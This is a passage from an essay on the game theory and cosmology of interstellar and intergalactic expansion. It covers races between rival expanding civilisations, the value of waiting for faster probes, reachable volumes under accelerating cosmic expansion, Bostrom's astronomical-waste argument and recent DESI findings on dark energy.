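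Once both sides reach the highest speed a probe can survive, extra resources no longer make their probes faster. The outcome then depends on luck, and either side might launch large numbers of unreliable probes in the hope that one arrives first. Sandberg thought this was one of the few cases in which devoting very large resources to expansion would be rational. An expander that objected to the waste, or to losing probes that carried minds, would launch fewer probes and so have a lower chance of arriving first.

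#### Waiting for faster probes

The faction that launches first may still be overtaken by a later, faster probe, a danger that *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel* (2017) calls the "incentive trap". Over a billion light-years at close to the speed of light, a probe that is faster by one part in a billion makes up for a year's delay. The paper also cites Kennedy's 2006 result that if the available speed grows exponentially, the sum of waiting time and travel time has a minimum.

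A short calculation shows where the minimum lies. If speed grows at a rate g per year, waiting one more year shortens a journey that now takes τ years by about gτ years. Waiting pays as long as gτ is greater than 1, so the best moment to leave is when

τ = 1/g

If probe speeds grow by 1 per cent a year, a civilisation that wants to reach a star as early as possible should leave when the journey would take 100 years. A journey to the other side of the galaxy takes at least 100,000 years at any speed, so the civilisation should keep waiting until progress has nearly stopped. If its probes already travelled at 0.9c, it would arrive earlier by waiting until improvements fell below about 0.000008c a year.

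Sandberg argued that rational competitors might all wait until their technology was mature, when the richer side would still win. The poorer side therefore has a reason to launch early and in secret. If everyone did wait, a scrupulous faction could use the time to deliberate without falling behind a self-maximiser.

#### Gathering resources first

The richer side can also lose by choosing a poor route. Sandberg gives the example of a race between two factions to a destination 200 light years away. The richer faction has 80 per cent of a solar system's resources, launches immediately at 0.83c and arrives after 240 years. The poorer faction takes 361 years if it refuses to gather resources from nearby systems first, but gathering them cuts the time to 214 years, so it wins by 26.

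Gathering for less than seven years does not provide enough energy to beat the richer faction, and gathering for more than 40 gives that faction too long a lead. Machines also need time to make a new system's resources usable. If this took 40 years, as Armstrong and Sandberg estimated elsewhere, the plan would fail over 200 light-years but could still work over much longer distances.

Sandberg thought the richer faction's immediate launch was a serious strategic mistake. It could have sent faster probes to the same nearby systems, claimed them, and launched from there itself. Whoever controls the neighbourhood has an advantage in every later race, so an expander loses the most by holding back at the beginning. But it needs only a modest amount of territory. The radius it must harvest grows only with the cube root of the energy it wants to put into each probe, and a solar system already has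 enough for very fast ones. An expander could take what it needed from lifeless systems and leave the rest of its neighbourhood alone.

#### Whether first arrival is final

Everything so far assumes that the first arrival keeps the system. Sandberg justifies this by arguing that a defender able to convert matter into energy could destroy its own resources before an invader took them. An attack would then use up some of the invader's resources and gain it none, so it would have no reason to attack unless it wanted something else.

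That threat is less convincing from a civilisation that cares about what it would destroy. The Eudaimonians might be unwilling to burn a system full of happy people to keep it from the Locusts, and the Locusts might know it. So a value-constrained expander could match its rival's speed and still lose territory afterwards. It might do better with machines that defended the system without destroying it, or with machines that it could no longer call off and that were committed to burning only uninhabited resources.

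### What cosmic expansion takes away

An expander with no rivals can take as long as it likes to fill its own galaxy, but it has limited time to reach distant ones. Gravity binds the Milky Way to the Local Group, a collection of about 55 galaxies. Nearly everything outside the group is moving away, and in the standard model of cosmology, where dark energy has a constant density, the expansion of space is accelerating. This limits how far even light can reach. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord 2021) calls the region within this limit the affectable universe and estimates that it contains about 20 billion galaxies.

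A probe that maintains a constant fraction of the speed of light can reach that fraction of the distance light can. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so probes travelling at 0.1c can reach only a thousandth of the affectable universe. The expansion of space gradually slows a coasting probe relative to the galaxies it passes, so the probe has to stop and accelerate again to maintain its speed.

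Sandberg reports Stuart Armstrong's calculations of how much difference this makes. With the values they used, light can reach 4.71 billion parsecs, slightly less than Ord's figure. The table gives the reach of a single launch and of a probe that stops every billion years to regain its original speed. The distances for 0.8c follow from the percentage gains Sandberg gives.

| Speed at launch | Reach without stopping | Share of volume | Reach with stops | Share of volume |
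|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5c | 1.24 billion parsecs | 2% | 2.31 billion parsecs | 12% |
| 0.8c | 2.34 billion parsecs | 12% | 3.74 billion parsecs | 50% |

At 0.5c, stopping along the way makes about six times as many galaxies reachable, and takes a probe about as far as it would get at 0.8c without stopping. Long pauses were the most damaging kind of restraint within the galaxy because each journey was so short. Between galaxies, the expander needs to stop anyway, and pausing for a million years after every billion years of travel adds only a thousandth to the travel time.

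An expander that delays its first launch also loses little at first. According to Ord, the affectable universe loses about one part in five billion of its volume each year, or roughly three galaxies. A delay of a million years loses about 0.02 per cent, a hundred million years 2 per cent, and a billion years 20 per cent. After about 150 billion years, only the Local Group would be left. These percentages are much the same for any travel speed above about 0.02c.

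The table uses Ord's figures to compare some of the restraints from earlier sections with reductions in speed. It applies to an expander that has no rivals, starts from close to the speed of light and stops often enough to keep its speed up.

| Restraint | Share of the affectable universe lost | Galaxies lost |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate for a century before launching | 0.000002% | 300 |
| Deliberate for 10,000 years before launching | 0.0002% | 30,000 |
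| Travel at 0.99999c instead of 0.999999c | 0.003% | Half a million |
| Spend an extra billion years filling the home galaxy before going farther | 20% | 4 billion |
| Travel at 0.5c | 87.5% | 17.5 billion |
| Travel at 0.01c | 99.9999% | All but 20,000 |

The last row is only a rough guide. Ord notes that at speeds below about 0.02c, the number of reachable galaxies depends on how galaxies are arranged near the starting point. Below about 0.002c, a probe launched from Earth's position would have to work its way outwards before it could escape the Milky Way.

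At this scale, a head start can permanently make up for a lower speed. If one expander leaves a billion years before another from the same place, the later one can reach only 80 per cent of the volume it could have reached had they left together, or about 93 per cent of the distance. An expander with a billion-year lead and 93 per cent of its rival's speed would therefore never be overtaken, because cosmic expansion would put the most distant galaxies out of the rival's reach before it could catch up.

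#### Goals that stop at the horizon

How far an expander wants to go depends on whether it cares about places it will never hear from. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, calculated how many messages a distant colony and its home galaxy can exchange before cosmic expansion separates them for good. If the expansion's speed is v, as a fraction of c, and light can travel a distance D from now on, then n messages are possible out to a distance of

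Rₙ = vD / (1 + vn)

A colony beyond R₁ cannot send any message home. That region makes up seven-eighths of the final volume for an expansion at nearly the speed of light, and half of the final volume for one at 0.26c.

Bostrom expected even an agent concerned only with its home planet to harvest the rest of the universe. Olson pointed out that territory beyond R₁ could not improve such an agent's calculations or defences, so it should stop there. If it expanded at nearly the speed of light, it would settle an eighth of the volume it could reach. An agent that required its colonies to be able to ask a question and receive an answer would have to stop at R₂, with a twenty-seventh of the volume. An agent that valued happy lives wherever they were would have no reason to stop at either distance.

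No similar limit applies inside the galaxy, because gravity keeps its stars together and messages can pass between them indefinitely. Even between galaxies, the limit wouldn't stop colonists who wanted new territory for themselves. Olson noted that expansion would continue if each galaxy's settlers saw some value in the next galaxy, even if their goals had changed completely.

### Why an expander might accept the loss

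Three galaxies a year is an enormous loss in absolute terms. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated such losses in human lives. He assumed about ten trillion stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. If each star powered 10⁴² computer operations per second and simulating a human mind took 10¹⁷ operations per second, the supercluster could support 10³⁸ people at once. Each century of delay would then lose about 10³⁸ potential lives, or 10²⁹ a second. Even if only ten billion biological humans could live around each star, the loss would exceed ten trillion lives a second.

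Bostrom argued that someone who wants as many good lives as possible and does not discount the future should put safety ahead of speed, despite the losses from delay. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay wastes a small part of what they offer, while a catastrophe that prevented settlement would waste all of it. He estimated that lowering the risk of such a catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

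By Ord's figures, a civilisation could wait even longer if the loss is measured in galaxies, since the affectable universe takes 50 million years to shrink by 1 per cent. He concluded that a year's delay would be worthwhile if it improved the chance of a successful launch, or the quality of what the civilisation did in each galaxy, by one part in five billion. The same improvement in speed would more than justify the delay, because the volume a civilisation can reach grows with the cube of its speed.

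The energy lost during a delay may matter even less than the galaxies lost. Stars will radiate less than a thousandth of their mass as light, while matter falling towards a black hole can give off 5.7 per cent of its mass as energy. An expander that could exploit this would lose little by missing the starlight emitted before it arrived. It might even leave its resources unused for a very long time, because the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information is proportional to temperature, and the universe is getting colder. Ord calculates that in 500 billion years the same energy could in principle support a trillion times as much computation, although he notes that other researchers have questioned whether waiting is useful and that practical limits might apply much sooner. An expander persuaded by this would claim territory early but wait to use it, as the Eudaimonians do.

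Bostrom's reasoning also applies to agents that are not benevolent. A self-maximiser that wants as many copies as possible also loses everything if its launch fails, so it should accept the same delay for the same reduction in risk. Waiting ten million years to make its probes safe would therefore not show that a civilisation had scruples. The two kinds of expander would, however, count different outcomes as failures. A self-maximiser might not care if a faulty design filled the galaxy with miserable copies, but the Eudaimonians would consider that a disaster and spend time ruling it out.

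Some benevolent agents would be less willing to wait. Bostrom considered a view on which our obligations are mainly to people who exist now or will exist anyway, so that failing to create extra people is no loss. Someone who held this view would still want to avoid a catastrophe, but would also want advanced technology soon enough to save people now alive. An expander that served living makers might hurry for that reason. This urgency would mostly affect how soon they developed the technology and began to expand, since crossing the galaxy takes at least 100,000 years and few of the makers' needs could depend on reaching the far side.

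The case for patience also depends on nobody else taking the territory. If a neighbour 10 light-years away is launching now at nearly the speed of light, an expander that waits a year loses a tenth of everything it would otherwise have won. To be worthwhile, the year would have to raise its chance of success by about a tenth, which is half a billion times the improvement that Ord requires of an expander on its own. An agent could reasonably wait ten million years in an empty universe but launch within months if it discovered a rival, without any change in its values.

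### If dark energy changes

How far an expander can reach and how much it loses by delaying both depend on how dark energy behaves in the future. Cosmologists describe dark energy by w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density. In the standard model, w is always −1. Ord explains that if w were constant and between −1 and −1/3, acceleration would continue and only a finite number of galaxies would be reachable, much as in the standard model. If w were above −1/3, there would be no such limit. If w were below −1, the expansion of the universe would eventually tear galaxies and even atoms apart, leaving much less time for everything.

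The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) measures the history of cosmic expansion from the distribution of galaxies. Combined with data on supernovae and the cosmic microwave background, its results favour a w that changes over time and is now above −1. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Dark Energy in the DESI Era*, report a statistical significance of up to 4.2 standard deviations, though this varies considerably with the choice of data. They consider the evidence intriguing but far from conclusive, since measurement errors could still explain it.

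Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues (2025), in *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025*, found the evidence for weakening dark energy more compelling. They fitted one model to the data and obtained a 93.8 per cent preference for a future in which dark energy's density becomes negative, which might make the universe collapse. The percentage assumes that model, so it is not the probability that the universe will collapse.

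If cosmic acceleration faded without a collapse, a slow expander could eventually reach any galaxy and would lose territory only to rivals. A collapse would set a new deadline, and the distance an expander could cover before then would again be proportional to its speed. An expander at half the speed would therefore reach an eighth of the volume.
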